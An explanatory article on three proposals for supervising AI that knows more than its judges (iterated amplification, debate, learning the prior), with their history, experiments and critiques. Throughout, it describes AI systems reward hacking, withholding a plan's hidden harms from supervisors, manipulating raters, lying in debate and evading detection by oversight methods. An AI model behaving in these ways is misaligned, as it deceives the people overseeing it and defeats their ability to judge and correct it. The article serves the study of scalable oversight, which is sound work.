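# Debate, Iterated Amplification and Learning the Prior: Three Proposals for Supervising AI That Knows More Than Its Judges

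## What problem are the three proposals meant to solve?

Iterated amplification, debate and learning the prior are proposals for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check for themselves. A small group of researchers at OpenAI developed them between 2018 and 2021. The proposals use quite different methods, but all are meant to address the problem of where a training signal can come from once AI systems know more than the people training them.

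Developers train a modern AI system by choosing an objective, which is a numerical score for how well the system is doing. A learning algorithm then adjusts the system's internal parameters to improve the score. For some tasks a program can compute the score, as when it applies the rules of Go to determine who won a game. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call such a score an algorithmic training signal and point out that most useful tasks don't have one. For those tasks the signal has to come from people.

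### Demonstrations, verdicts and the tasks beyond both

The simplest way for people to train a model is by demonstration. Someone labels thousands of photographs, or steers a robot arm by remote control, and the model learns to reproduce what that person did. This works as long as a person can do the task, but the model's skill is limited to roughly that person's level.

People can often recognise good work that they could not produce. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot doing a backflip with controls that no human would find natural. Anyone can watch two attempts and say which looks more like a backflip, even though hardly anyone could operate the controls. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect such verdicts, train a reward model to predict them, and then train the main model by trial and error to score highly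 with the reward model. The reward model saves labour by standing in for the human in most of the training. Irving and colleagues compare the step from training on demonstrations to training on verdicts with the step in computer science from problems that are easy to solve (the class P) to problems whose solutions are easy to check (the class NP).

In either case there is a supervisor, meaning the person, or trusted weaker model, whose answers or verdicts supply the training signal.

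There are also tasks that a supervisor can neither do nor judge. Christiano and colleagues call these tasks "beyond human scale" and list setting economic policy, advancing the scientific frontier and managing the security of a large computer network. For some of them, the results eventually show whether the task was done well. A city finds out whether its new transit system was a good idea, but in their example each data point takes ten years, which is too slow for training. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes a more everyday case, in which a reader who does not follow the science in an AI-written report cannot give the feedback that would make the report more accurate.

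Developers who lack the right signal fall back on a proxy, a measurable quantity that usually goes along with what they want. User satisfaction is a decent proxy for benefit to users until a learning algorithm optimises strongly for it. Christiano and colleagues warn that the system may then keep up false appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the reward by exploiting the supervisor's errors instead of doing the task better. It had appeared in small experiments by 2019. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues cite an agent in a three-dimensional simulator that learned the wrong behaviour because it looked right in the flat video clip the evaluator was watching. They add that if you hire a physicist to answer questions and pay according to how good the answers look to a layperson, you should expect lazy answers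 and some wrong ones.

### Outer alignment

All of this falls under outer alignment, the problem of choosing a training objective that, if fully optimised, yields the behaviour people want. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term and contrasted it with inner alignment, which concerns whether the trained system pursues the objective it was trained on or something else that happened to earn the same score.

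Their example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes and earns 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in training is red, so an agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn the same reward, and training does not favor either one. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the second agent will navigate competently to a red object instead of a door. The objective was correct, so outer alignment held, but inner alignment failed. In the physicist example, outer alignment fails because the pay scheme itself is wrong, and a physicist who responded to it perfectly would be the worst one to hire.

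The three proposals are attempts to solve the outer problem. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, presents debate as a source of training signal for complex goals and leaves robustness to other techniques. Barnes made the same distinction in an interview with Filan (2021) on the AI safety podcast AXRP, saying that debate will not help with a robot that walks off a cliff because it doesn't know what cliffs are.

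In a later interview with Filan (2021), Christiano says he thinks of outer and inner alignment as a two-step plan (first find a good objective, then build a system that has internalised it), though he doubts that a finished solution will divide neatly into these steps. He treats the outer problem as a warm-up. To define it precisely, he sets high-stakes decisions aside. If the reward captures what people care about, and no single decision can do much damage, then developers can keep retraining the system on its latest mistakes. The system may behave badly for a while after circumstances change, but retraining eventually corrects it. This argument fails if a single mistake can cause an irreversible catastrophe, so a good objective is enough for safety only where errors are survivable.

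### A plan with a hidden cost

A made-up example shows the failure that most concerned these researchers. Suppose a model proposes designs for a transit system, and a supervisor scores each design on the costs and benefits visible in the documents. Design A scores 10 and design B scores 7. But the model's forecasts imply that A's cheap tunnels will flood within a decade, a loss worth 8, which the supervisor can't tell from the documents. A is really worth 2, but training on the supervisor's scores teaches the model to recommend it over B.

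Training also teaches the model to leave out the flooding. Recommending A scores 2 if the model mentions the flooding and 10 if it doesn't, while recommending B scores 7. A stronger model makes the problem worse because it can search through more designs, and when the score is flawed, the design that scores highest will tend to be one whose harms the supervisor cannot see.

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* states the standard that such a model violates: if a model recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences, it should also tell people what those consequences are. If the supervisor had known about the flooding, A would have scored 2 from the start and training would have steered the model towards B. Barnes and Christiano limit the claim to misalignment, not incompetence. If the model contains no forecast of flooding, no training signal can bring one out, and the remedy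 is a better model.

### The shared goal

Barnes and Christiano turn this standard into a requirement on training methods. A method should favour the correct answer to a problem whenever the model can efficiently find it, using only a tractable number of human judgements and a reasonable amount of computation by the model.

The requirement applies only where the model could find the right answer, but the clause about human judgements makes it hard to meet. A committee of experts could perhaps spend a year auditing one transit plan, but training needs scores for a great many answers, so a method that takes a year of expert time for each is impractical. Each proposal tries a different way to make the supervisor's limited attention go further. Iterated amplification gives the supervisor copies of the model as assistants, debate has a second model attack the first one's answer, and learning the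 prior has people assess written background assumptions that a search has fitted to the data.

In their interview, Barnes gave Filan two reasons for aiming at everything the model knows, even though most of it is surely harmless. A supervisor with access to all of the model's knowledge can ask whether a plan involves deception, or anything else people would object to, and can train against it. People could also pursue their own goals using any knowledge the model could use to pursue its own. Both reasons show that access to everything the model knows would be sufficient. Barnes was less sure that it is necessary, and hoped it is not. That doubt deserves some weight, because a less complete method might still catch the dangerous plans, and showing that one of the proposals misses some knowledge does not by itself show that it misses anything important.

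### Why a safe method has to be competitive

People could avoid the problem entirely by using AI only on tasks they can check. The three proposals don't accept that limit because they are meant to be competitive as well as safe, meaning that the resulting AI should be nearly as capable as one built by an unsafe method and cost little more.

Christiano's argument for this, as he told Filan, starts with an algorithm whose outputs are unusually profitable and also unusually likely to lead to disaster, in both cases for reasons nobody understands. A cautious company that declines to use them gives up profit to its rivals. Over time, the people willing to accept the risk end up making the decisions. A safe method that performs much worse therefore protects only those who adopt it, and they lose influence by adopting it. Christiano said this emphasis on competitiveness was his biggest difference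 from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding writer on AI risk who treats it as much less central.

The argument assumes that governments and companies would struggle to agree to hold back. If they could agree, a slower and safer method might be good enough. Irving and colleagues allow for this when they write that AI would keep most of its value after a delay, provided the delay is acceptable. Christiano regards such agreement as a very hard coordination problem.

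Competitiveness is also the proposals' weakest point. Irving and colleagues hope that models trained by debate will be about as strong as models trained with no safety measures, but they note that debate could fall short because arguing for an answer may take more capacity than knowing it, and because human verdicts are slow compared with automatic scores from a simulated environment. OpenAI's announcement adds that debating takes more computation than answering directly. Christiano sets an equally high standard in *Learning the prior* (posted as paulfchristiano, 2020). He wants the method's forecasts to be at least as good as those from ordinary model fitting, and the search involved to be nearly as easy.

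### IID data and distribution shift

For the third proposal, it matters a great deal whether data are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that training and test examples are separate random draws from the same pool. With enough IID examples, a model that does well in training will do about as well on average in the test. Distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is used on, removes that guarantee.

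*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) illustrates the point with dog photographs. In the labelled training set, every husky happens to be standing on snow. Two rules fit these data equally well: a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or a husky is any picture with many white pixels in the lower half. A neural network may well learn the second rule. Nobody would notice the error on new photographs where the huskies are also on snow, but the network would fail to recognise a husky on grass.

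The same gap exists between questions people can check and questions they cannot. Developers can train only on the first kind but would most like to use the model on the second. A model that answers truthfully and one that answers as a human would both fit the training data, because their answers differ only on questions people cannot check. Amplification and debate would shrink the gap by letting people score more questions, though Barnes thought it unlikely that they would cover everything a model might have learned.

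Even with IID data, a model can get through training without a visible failure and then fail catastrophically in use, as Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in a comment on Christiano's post. Suppose a model is trained on N examples, then used on 10N more from the same pool, and gives a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10N) each time. It has about a 90 per cent chance of giving no catastrophic answers in training, but about a 63 per cent chance of giving at least one in use. Christiano agreed that random sampling bounds only average quality and that rare failures need a separate remedy. He argued, however, that without a signal that is right on average, developers have no way to tell good behaviour from bad.

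### The proposals in order, and the people behind them

OpenAI announced debate on 3 May 2018 and the paper on amplification followed in October, but the idea of amplification came first. Irving and colleagues report that they came upon debate while trying to understand amplification better, and Barnes credits amplification to Paul Christiano and debate to Geoffrey Irving. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI that included Barnes, Christiano and Irving tested debate with human debaters. *Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020), published on 3 June, argued that models may acquire important knowledge that people can't check directly or train the models to report, and that amplification and debate would probably not reach all of it. Christiano posted learning the prior on 5 July as a possible answer, and Barnes restated a simplified version as imitative generalisation in January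 2021.

The group's members have since moved to different organisations. Christiano left to found the Alignment Research Center, Barnes founded the evaluation organisation METR, and Dario Amodei, a co-author of both 2018 papers, co-founded Anthropic. Irving kept working on debate, including with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras on *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. He became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that is one of the places where research on debate continues in 2026.

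## How does iterated amplification work?

Iterated amplification trains a model to imitate a person who answers hard questions with the help of copies of that model. At first the copies answer at random because the model is untrained, so the person works more or less alone. As the copies improve, the person can use them to answer harder questions, and those answers become the next training data.

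### The loop

Christiano and colleagues call the model X, the human expert H, and the two working together Amplify(X). When H receives a question, H asks a copy of X a sub-question whose answer would help, reads the answer, and asks another. After a fixed number of exchanges, H answers the original question. Developers then train X to predict H's answer from the original question alone. In this step, which researchers call distillation, a fast model learns to reproduce the answers of a slower process. The loop then repeats with the improved X.

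Suppose the question is which of two transit designs is better. H might ask one copy to compare their usefulness, another to compare their costs, and a third to search each design for risks. Each of these questions splits further, so that cost breaks down into construction, maintenance and disruption, and eventually into small questions such as the interest rate on the city's debt. A copy asked what could go wrong with the cheap tunnels has a reason to mention that they will flood. H must then decide how much a flooded tunnel matters against a lower price. X learns that trade-off, along with the facts, from how H combines the answers, without anyone writing it down as a formula.

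H doesn't have to read everything. If the question concerns a hundred-page design document, H can keep splitting the question, without seeing most of the pages, until each sub-question depends on a few isolated facts.

Involving a real person in every training example would still be far too slow, so the method trains a second model, H', to predict the sub-questions H asks and how H combines the answers. H handles a sample of questions, H' replaces H on the rest, and X trains on the results. H' has to keep learning because X's answers keep changing.

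### Why a few sub-questions are enough

In each round H asks only a few sub-questions, but the answers build on the work of earlier rounds. If H asks five each time, then after ten rounds a single answer can rest on about ten million of the simplest questions (5^10), though H never reads more than five answers at a time. Nobody writes out the whole tree of questions, and the trained X doesn't work through it either. X answers directly, and may have learned a quite different way to reach the answer.

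For example, one of the paper's test tasks is to find where an item ends up after a permutation is applied many times. A permutation is a rule that sends each item in a set to an item in the same set, with no two items going to the same place. To find where item x ends up after 64 applications, H asks a copy of X where x ends up after 32 and is told y. H then asks where y ends up after 32 applications and gives the reply as the final answer. If σ is the rule, this uses the fact that σ⁶⁴(x) = σ³²(σ³²(x)). For an odd number such as 33, H asks twice for 16 applications and looks up one more step in the table that defines the rule.

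Each request for 32 applications is split into two requests for 16, and so on, down to 64 single look-ups in total. Training starts with the smallest requests and works up. H can work out two or three applications alone by looking them up, and X learns to copy those answers. With X's help, H can manage four to seven applications, then eight to fifteen, and so on. The hardest questions in the experiment required between 32 and 63.

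### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five tasks of this kind, using a hand-written program instead of a human as H. The program split the questions, and H' learned to imitate it.

| Task | What X had to work out | Calls to the splitting program |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Where an item lands after repeated applications | 7,000 |
| Assignments | The value of one variable in a chain of 64 definitions | 6,000 |
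| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all six-bit strings that fit a pattern | 10,000 |
| Union find | The label on the cluster that contains a given point, among 64 points | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links | 24,000 |

The team started with small versions of each task and made them larger whenever X could predict at least 85 per cent of its training answers. For comparison, they trained the same kind of model directly on correct answers. Amplification learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, though it used about twice as much computation per question. It needed only thousands or tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, which a person would have to supply, while direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

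The shortest-path task is the most interesting of the five because the program playing H has no method for finding the path directly. It asks X for the first step from the start towards the destination, then gets a second suggestion by asking X again or picking a neighbouring point at random. It asks X how far each is from the destination and keeps the nearer one. The suggestions begin as guesses and improve because the program keeps choosing the better of two.

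These results show that the loop can be stable without an answer key to train on, which was not obvious because the model learns from its own output. They don't show whether people can break real questions into sub-questions, a limitation stated in the paper. The designers also knew in advance which sub-questions would come up and could include them all in training. For a messier task, someone would first have to work out which sub-questions to include.

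### HCH, the ideal limit

If training worked perfectly and continued without end, X would answer as H would with the help of a machine that itself answers as H would with the help of such a machine, and so on. Christiano named this HCH, for "humans consulting HCH", after Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested making the acronym recursive. HCH is an idealised, unbounded tree of people who each answer a question by asking others sub-questions. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (posted as paulfchristiano, 2018), Christiano calls it the best precisely specified model so far of a person's "enlightened judgment", but also pretty problematic.

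One problem with the definition, pointed out by a commenter, cousin_it, is that many different machines could satisfy it, some of them weird. If H forwards every question to the machine and repeats the reply, a machine that always answers "yes" fits the definition, and so does one that always answers "no". Building the tree up level by level avoids the ambiguity. Level zero is H alone, level one is H consulting level zero, and so on. Amplification roughly follows this construction, but any mistakes made at lower levels carry over to higher ones.

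### Imitation or approval

The 2018 experiments trained X to imitate Amplify(X). Training could instead reward X for answers that H and the copies of X rate highly. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would need this kind of reward.

Evan Hubinger, who led the paper that introduced the term "outer alignment", thinks imitation is a safer training target than approval. Hubinger judges each target by asking what a model that scored perfectly on it would be like. A perfect imitator is HCH, which is made of people, and we can at least reason about what people would do. With approval, the tree also contains models searching for whatever answer will get the highest rating. Such a tree is unsafe if people's approval can be gamed, which Hubinger considers very likely. Raters could write their own answer first and then score how close the model came, but Hubinger doubts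 that this would help much, because seeing the model's answer may change how they score it.

Several commenters disagreed. One observed that human society is also made up of humans, yet it often does things that no single intelligent person would decide to do. William Saunders, who had earlier argued that the two kinds of amplification are much alike, worried that imitation cannot solve many problems unless the people in the tree start searching for high-approval answers themselves, which brings the gaming back. Instructions could forbid that kind of search, but this would limit what the tree can do. Another commenter gave an extreme example, in which everyone in the tree is told to answer only simple arithmetic questions, making the tree perfectly aligned but nearly useless.

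Hubinger conceded the point about usefulness, and said that a tree of carefully instructed people is more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned. Saunders wanted to use imitation wherever it was enough, and approval only as a fallback. That seems right to me only if imitation is enough in many cases, and we can't tell from the argument alone how many there are.

### What the method assumes about people

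Amplification needs H to coordinate several copies of X so that together they do better than one. Christiano and colleagues stress that each round needs only a small gain. If ten copies working together do 10 per cent better than one, X still has something to learn. The copies can also work one after another, and H does not have to manage conflicting interests among them.

The method becomes more demanding over many rounds. People must be able to divide a hard question into parts that one person can handle in a short time, and then divide those parts again, without losing whatever made the question hard. Mistakes must also stay rare, and people will sometimes split a question badly, which the hand-written program never did. The permutation question with 64 applications involves 63 splits. If each went wrong independently one time in a hundred, and any mistake spoiled the result, the final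 answer would be right only about 53 per cent of the time.

Someone in the tree must also know, or be able to work out, what the answer depends on, no matter how many people are added.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky set out his doubts several months before the paper appeared, in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018). It includes Christiano's replies between the paragraphs, which makes their disagreements unusually easy to see.

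The central objection is that a system built from aligned parts may not be aligned. Yudkowsky borrowed John Searle's thought experiment of a person in a room who follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols without understanding Chinese. If the room as a whole could understand something the person inside does not, the person's good intentions don't control what the room does. Christiano had described people who each live for a single day and pass questions to one another without seeing the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" and asked how the clerks' decency was supposed to affect its output.

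Christiano replied that misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures, not simply from combining parts. The plan was to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. He agreed that amplification fails if agents cannot become more capable this way.

Yudkowsky illustrated the worry with Hessian-free optimisation, a mathematical technique for training neural networks that has no simple everyday metaphor. He considered agents who know arithmetic and stop after a day, by which time they could learn algebra. He asked how any number of them, working in sequence, could invent the technique without blindly operating a larger program that none of them understands. Christiano thought that experiments should decide this, and suggested finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would predict different results. Distillation might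 help a little, since X can learn to handle a problem as a whole, but H still has to make sense of what X says.

They were closer on imitation. Yudkowsky found exact imitation the most interesting part of the proposal because it avoids a common problem with training by reward. If you reward a program for solving a Rubik's cube, you may get one that solves the cube and also manipulates the computer's memory to send out phone signals. An exact copy of a decent person would have no such side effects. But imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. A Go program whose moves a scholar could not tell from those of the master Shusaku is harder to build than one that beats him, so a machine able to imitate people that well would already be dangerous.

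Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he did not rely on it. He hoped instead that a smarter overseer would have some insight into the weaker model's reasoning, and that there would be ways to find the situations in which a model behaves worst. If either turned out to be impossible, he said, he would be largely convinced that the approach was doomed. The implausibility of perfect imitation also weakens Hubinger's later case for imitation, which concerns a model with a perfect score. A real imitator will fall short, and his argument is little help in estimating how much safety a given shortfall would lose.

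The last big worry was how much computation the method would need. An early idea for making imitation trustworthy was to train a million predictors and discard the unfaithful ones. Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown would make the method unworkable and said that even a tenfold one probably would. By then he had lost confidence in the early idea and preferred other techniques.

### From novels to deception

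Much of the dispute is about whether real intellectual work can be split up. The research organisation Ought studied this question under the name factored cognition, the idea that people can solve a large problem by working on small pieces in separate workspaces. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) cited Ought's work and said it was still an open question how far natural tasks can be divided this way.

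OpenAI researchers tried iterated amplification on a real task by training versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels averaging over 100,000 words. A fixed program cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until a single summary remained. At each level, people wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, without having to read the book. Collecting the same feedback on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

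Two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, wrote summaries, and rated the model's summaries on a seven-point scale. The best model scored 6 on just over 5 per cent of its summaries and 5 on more than 15 per cent. Human summaries sometimes received those scores too, but were much better on average.

The failures are more informative than the scores. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for their hand, and the wider chapter makes clear that this means a dance. The model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Raters at the next level checked each summary only against the summaries below it, not against the book, so they could not catch this kind of mistake. Whole-book summaries scored lower than summaries of individual parts. Splitting the book also tends to lose a theme such as growing resentment, when each hint of it is too slight to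 be included in a chapter summary.

The project also gives some evidence that training for approval can be more efficient than training for imitation, though approval may be the riskier target. On short passages, once there were 10,000 to 20,000 examples to imitate, training on people's comparisons was much more efficient than adding more examples. Comparisons also took a third as long to collect.

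This was only part of the loop, because a program did the splitting and nobody distilled the tree into a single model. Four years later, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) still listed iterated amplification among the oversight methods that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested splitting for oversight more directly, using questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident. The model split each question into about nine sub-tasks on average, sent the ones it was unsure of to people recruited online, and combined the answers. On factual search questions, accuracy rose from 45 per cent for people working unaided to 55 per cent with this method. It rose from 37.5 to 62.5 per cent on questions about long texts, and from 0 to 18 per cent on a set of very hard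 expert questions.

Accuracy fell to zero on all three sets of questions about deception, which were about whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. When the transcript was about gardening, the model produced sub-tasks about gardening advice, and none of them covered whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Guessing on yes-or-no questions would have scored above zero, so the combined answers probably didn't address the question at all.

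The samples are too small to support strong conclusions. The gain on factual questions was two extra correct answers out of 20, and the three deception sets together contain 17 questions. On long texts, people handled only 0.5 per cent of the sub-tasks and the result equalled the model's own score, so almost none of that gain came from dividing work between people and a model. Still, the explanation for the deception result is convincing, and it matters for amplification. Splitting a task can preserve everything a conversation is about but lose the reason for reading it. In amplification, H chooses the sub-questions and might avoid this mistake, but H' and eventually X are meant to take over choosing them.

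Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, credit Xu and colleagues with the deception finding and tried to repair the method. In their version, the model stated the overall objective and explained how each sub-task served it. They tested this on 3,957 questions, with 416 raters across the whole study. Overall human accuracy rose from 62.5 to 64.5 per cent, but on questions that Google's Gemini model got wrong on its own, it fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent.

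The researchers did not assign raters to conditions at random, so the method may not have caused all of that drop. The drop is still a bad sign, because H is there to supply judgement that X lacks. On one set of questions about cultural knowledge, the model had already filled in 96 per cent of the sub-tasks, which left people mostly reviewing its answers. If H tends to accept what the copies say, amplification will train X on its own mistakes that H has approved.

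### How today's recursive agents differ

Many AI systems now split tasks among copies of themselves, which closely resembles amplification. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to do this well. The model decides when to launch a copy, what to ask it, and how to use the reply. Each copy is rewarded for completing its own task and, in some experiments, receives a bonus based on the share of its sub-tasks that succeeded. The trained agents delegated up to ten levels deep and solved harder tasks than any in their training. On tasks with independent parts, they finished up to 2.5 times faster than a single agent.

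Recursion doesn't always help. In *DAR* (2026), a study of reasoning about rules, GPT-5.1 answered 86 per cent of one set of airline questions correctly when asked directly, but only 12.5 per cent with a recursive set-up. On yes-or-no questions, the two methods did about equally well. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) reports that trained recursive systems carry over to new tasks when the underlying model can already do the sub-tasks. But when given four tasks in a row, the trained model usually worked through them itself instead of handing each one to a copy.

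These systems use recursion to get more done, and they keep the tree running when people use them. Amplification uses the tree to produce training data and then discards it. The bigger difference is where the standard of success comes from. In amplification, H sets it by deciding what to ask and what counts as a good answer. In their long-document experiment, Gandhi and colleagues instead used an answer key for the overall task and another AI model to judge the sub-tasks.

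## How does debate work?

In amplification, the supervisor has to think of the right sub-questions. In debate, two models do that job by arguing against each other, and the supervisor judges which one won.

### The rules

Irving and colleagues set out the simplest version in five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
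4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning.

The judge follows plain instructions, such as to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing. Both debaters can be copies of one model, which improves by playing against itself, as the strongest Go programs do. A reward model can replace the human judge in most debates. After training, the debate is optional, and the model can stop at step 2 and give its answer.

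When a question or answer is too long for the judge to read, such as a hundred-page report, the debaters can reveal short extracts during the debate. The judge must be able to trust that these extracts are genuine, because otherwise the debaters could disagree about what the text says and the judge couldn't tell who was right.

Each debater chooses which answer to defend, and both may choose the true one. In experiments, however, researchers often assign one debater a false answer to test whether the honest debater would win.

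### Why lying should be hard

Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues call their central claim. They treat it as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. Where the claim holds, a debater who lies gives the opponent a way to win, so honesty is the best strategy for both.

"AI Safety via Debate" describes a website where people could try debate. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. The players can say anything, true or false, and each may reveal one real pixel. Suppose Alice truthfully says that the animal is a cat and that a small rectangle contains its green eye. Bob, who is arguing for a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would show green above or below the rectangle as well. Each lie commits Bob to further claims about the picture, until the dispute comes down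 to a single pixel, which Alice reveals. Often neither player needs to reveal a pixel, because if Alice states a pixel's colour and Bob doesn't reveal that pixel to contradict her, the judge can assume she is right.

When people at OpenAI played this informally, the honest player tended to win. Irving and colleagues mention in the announcement that they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because inventing a detailed lie is hard. The honest player's wins are therefore weaker support for the central claim than they look, since inventing such a lie might not be hard for a strong model.

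Even if honesty is the best strategy, the debaters have to learn it and keep using it throughout training. In one possible failure that Irving and colleagues describe, both debaters learn to be honest and, since neither lies any more, forget how to expose lies. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while. Training against a pool of older opponents sometimes prevents such cycles, but no theory guarantees that self-play will settle on the best strategy. The debaters also have to be about equally strong, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. Equal strength is easy to arrange when they are copies of each other.

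### Why one line of argument is enough

The paper's main example is a debate between Alice and Bob about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska. A judge who hears only this can't tell whether somewhere else would be better. Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

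The debate continues until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and gives up. The judge's confidence is not a good reason to stop. The judge might have felt sure about Bali after Bob's first move because they had forgotten about the passport, then sure about Alaska after Alice's reply because they didn't know about the expedited service.

The debaters leave out many considerations, such as Bali's nicer beaches, Alaska's pleasant summers, and the fact that Hawaii is both warm and in the United States. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, Bob should have won, because she would have been admitting that Alaska was not the best answer. That change of mind would be welcome in an ordinary conversation, but in a debate the judge needs to know whether the original answer holds up against the best objection to it.

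The full case for an answer is a tree containing every objection, every reply to each objection, and so on. If there are five possible statements at each turn, six turns produce 15,625 possible debates (5⁶), and the judge sees only one. That debate is informative because the losing debater could have raised any objection at each turn and picked the one most likely to win, so the objections nobody raised would probably have done no better. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching one game and counting the score, without understanding the moves. But if the losing debater overlooks the best objection, the judge learns little from seeing the other debater win.

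Debate can also shorten an argument in which each step depends on the one before. Suppose Alice claims to know the state of a simulation after a billion steps. She gives its state at the end and at the halfway point, and Bob says which half contains an error. Alice then gives the state at the middle of that half, and Bob chooses again. After about 30 rounds, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

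This only works for a simulation without randomness. If each step includes some noise, a dishonest Alice can choose random outcomes that are each plausible but together lead to a very improbable result. Bob then has no faulty step to point to. Irving and colleagues found no natural way to debate such cases and left the problem open.

### From P to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues used an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, to study how hard a question a limited judge can settle in this way. They replaced the human judge with H, a fixed program that reads some text and outputs true or false. H must run in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of its input's length n (such as n² or n³, but not 2ⁿ). The debaters have unlimited computing power.

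Suppose first that H answers the question q alone, without debaters. This is written H(q), and the problems that H can solve this way make up the class P. One example is adding up the costs of a transit plan to check whether it is within budget.

Now let one model make one statement, x, which H checks. The answer is yes if some x would satisfy H:

∃x H(q, x)

The symbol ∃ means "there exists". An example is the question of whether there exists a timetable that lets a railway run all its trains without two of them needing the same platform at once. Finding such a timetable may be extremely hard, but H can quickly check one that someone else produces. Problems like this make up the class NP.

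Next, let a second model reply:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

The symbol ∀ means "for all", so the formula is true if Alice can make a statement x that Bob cannot defeat with any reply y. The holiday question has this form if the judge can compare any two destinations. Alice names one and Bob names the strongest rival he can find, so the judge compares only those two. Alice is sure to win only if her choice is at least as good as every other place in the world. Problems of this kind form the second level of what computer scientists call the polynomial hierarchy.

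With more turns, the symbols alternate:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

In words, this means that Alice has an opening statement that lets her answer whatever Bob replies, then whatever he says next, and so on, so that H ends up accepting. Each extra turn moves up one level of the hierarchy. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play at Go with a limit on the number of turns. To argue about whether the first player wins, the debaters can play the game, and the judge only has to check the rules and count the score.

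*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the mathematics behind the debate proposal, in which all-powerful provers try to persuade a polynomial-time judge, to earlier work by Chandra and co-authors in 1981. Nobody has proved that the levels differ, and if P equaled NP, every level with a fixed number of turns would collapse into P. In October 2026 an AI at OpenAI found a faster method than experts had thought possible for 3-SAT, a standard NP problem. A computer-checked proof confirms that the method is fast enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis, which had ruled such methods out. The method still takes more than polynomial time, so whether P equals NP remains open, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains.

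The PSPACE result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies the rule without error. It also lets the mathematician choose a different rule H for each problem, whereas developers have to work with existing human judges. Irving and colleagues call the result only an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They take from it that a weak judge does not, in principle, limit what debaters can learn to answer truthfully.

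### A judge who sees six pixels

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so the first experiment used images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognise a digit from a few inked pixels chosen at random. Two debaters saw the whole image, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel each until the judge had seen four or six. Neither could misreport a pixel, but the one arguing for the wrong digit could choose misleading ones.

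The debaters were search programs, not trained models. Before each move, they tried 10,000 continuations and could consult the judge during this search. This made them close to perfect players, so the researchers could study the game separately from the problem of learning to play it.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest debater wins, liar can change answer | Honest debater wins, both commit to an answer |
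|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

When the honest debater wins, the judge has picked the right digit, so the honest debater's win rate is also the judge's accuracy. With six pixels revealed and the debaters committed to their answers in advance, debate raised that accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent, even though the lying debater chose half the pixels. An image of a 5 tends to contain more pixels that distinguish it from a 6 than pixels that make it look like a 6.

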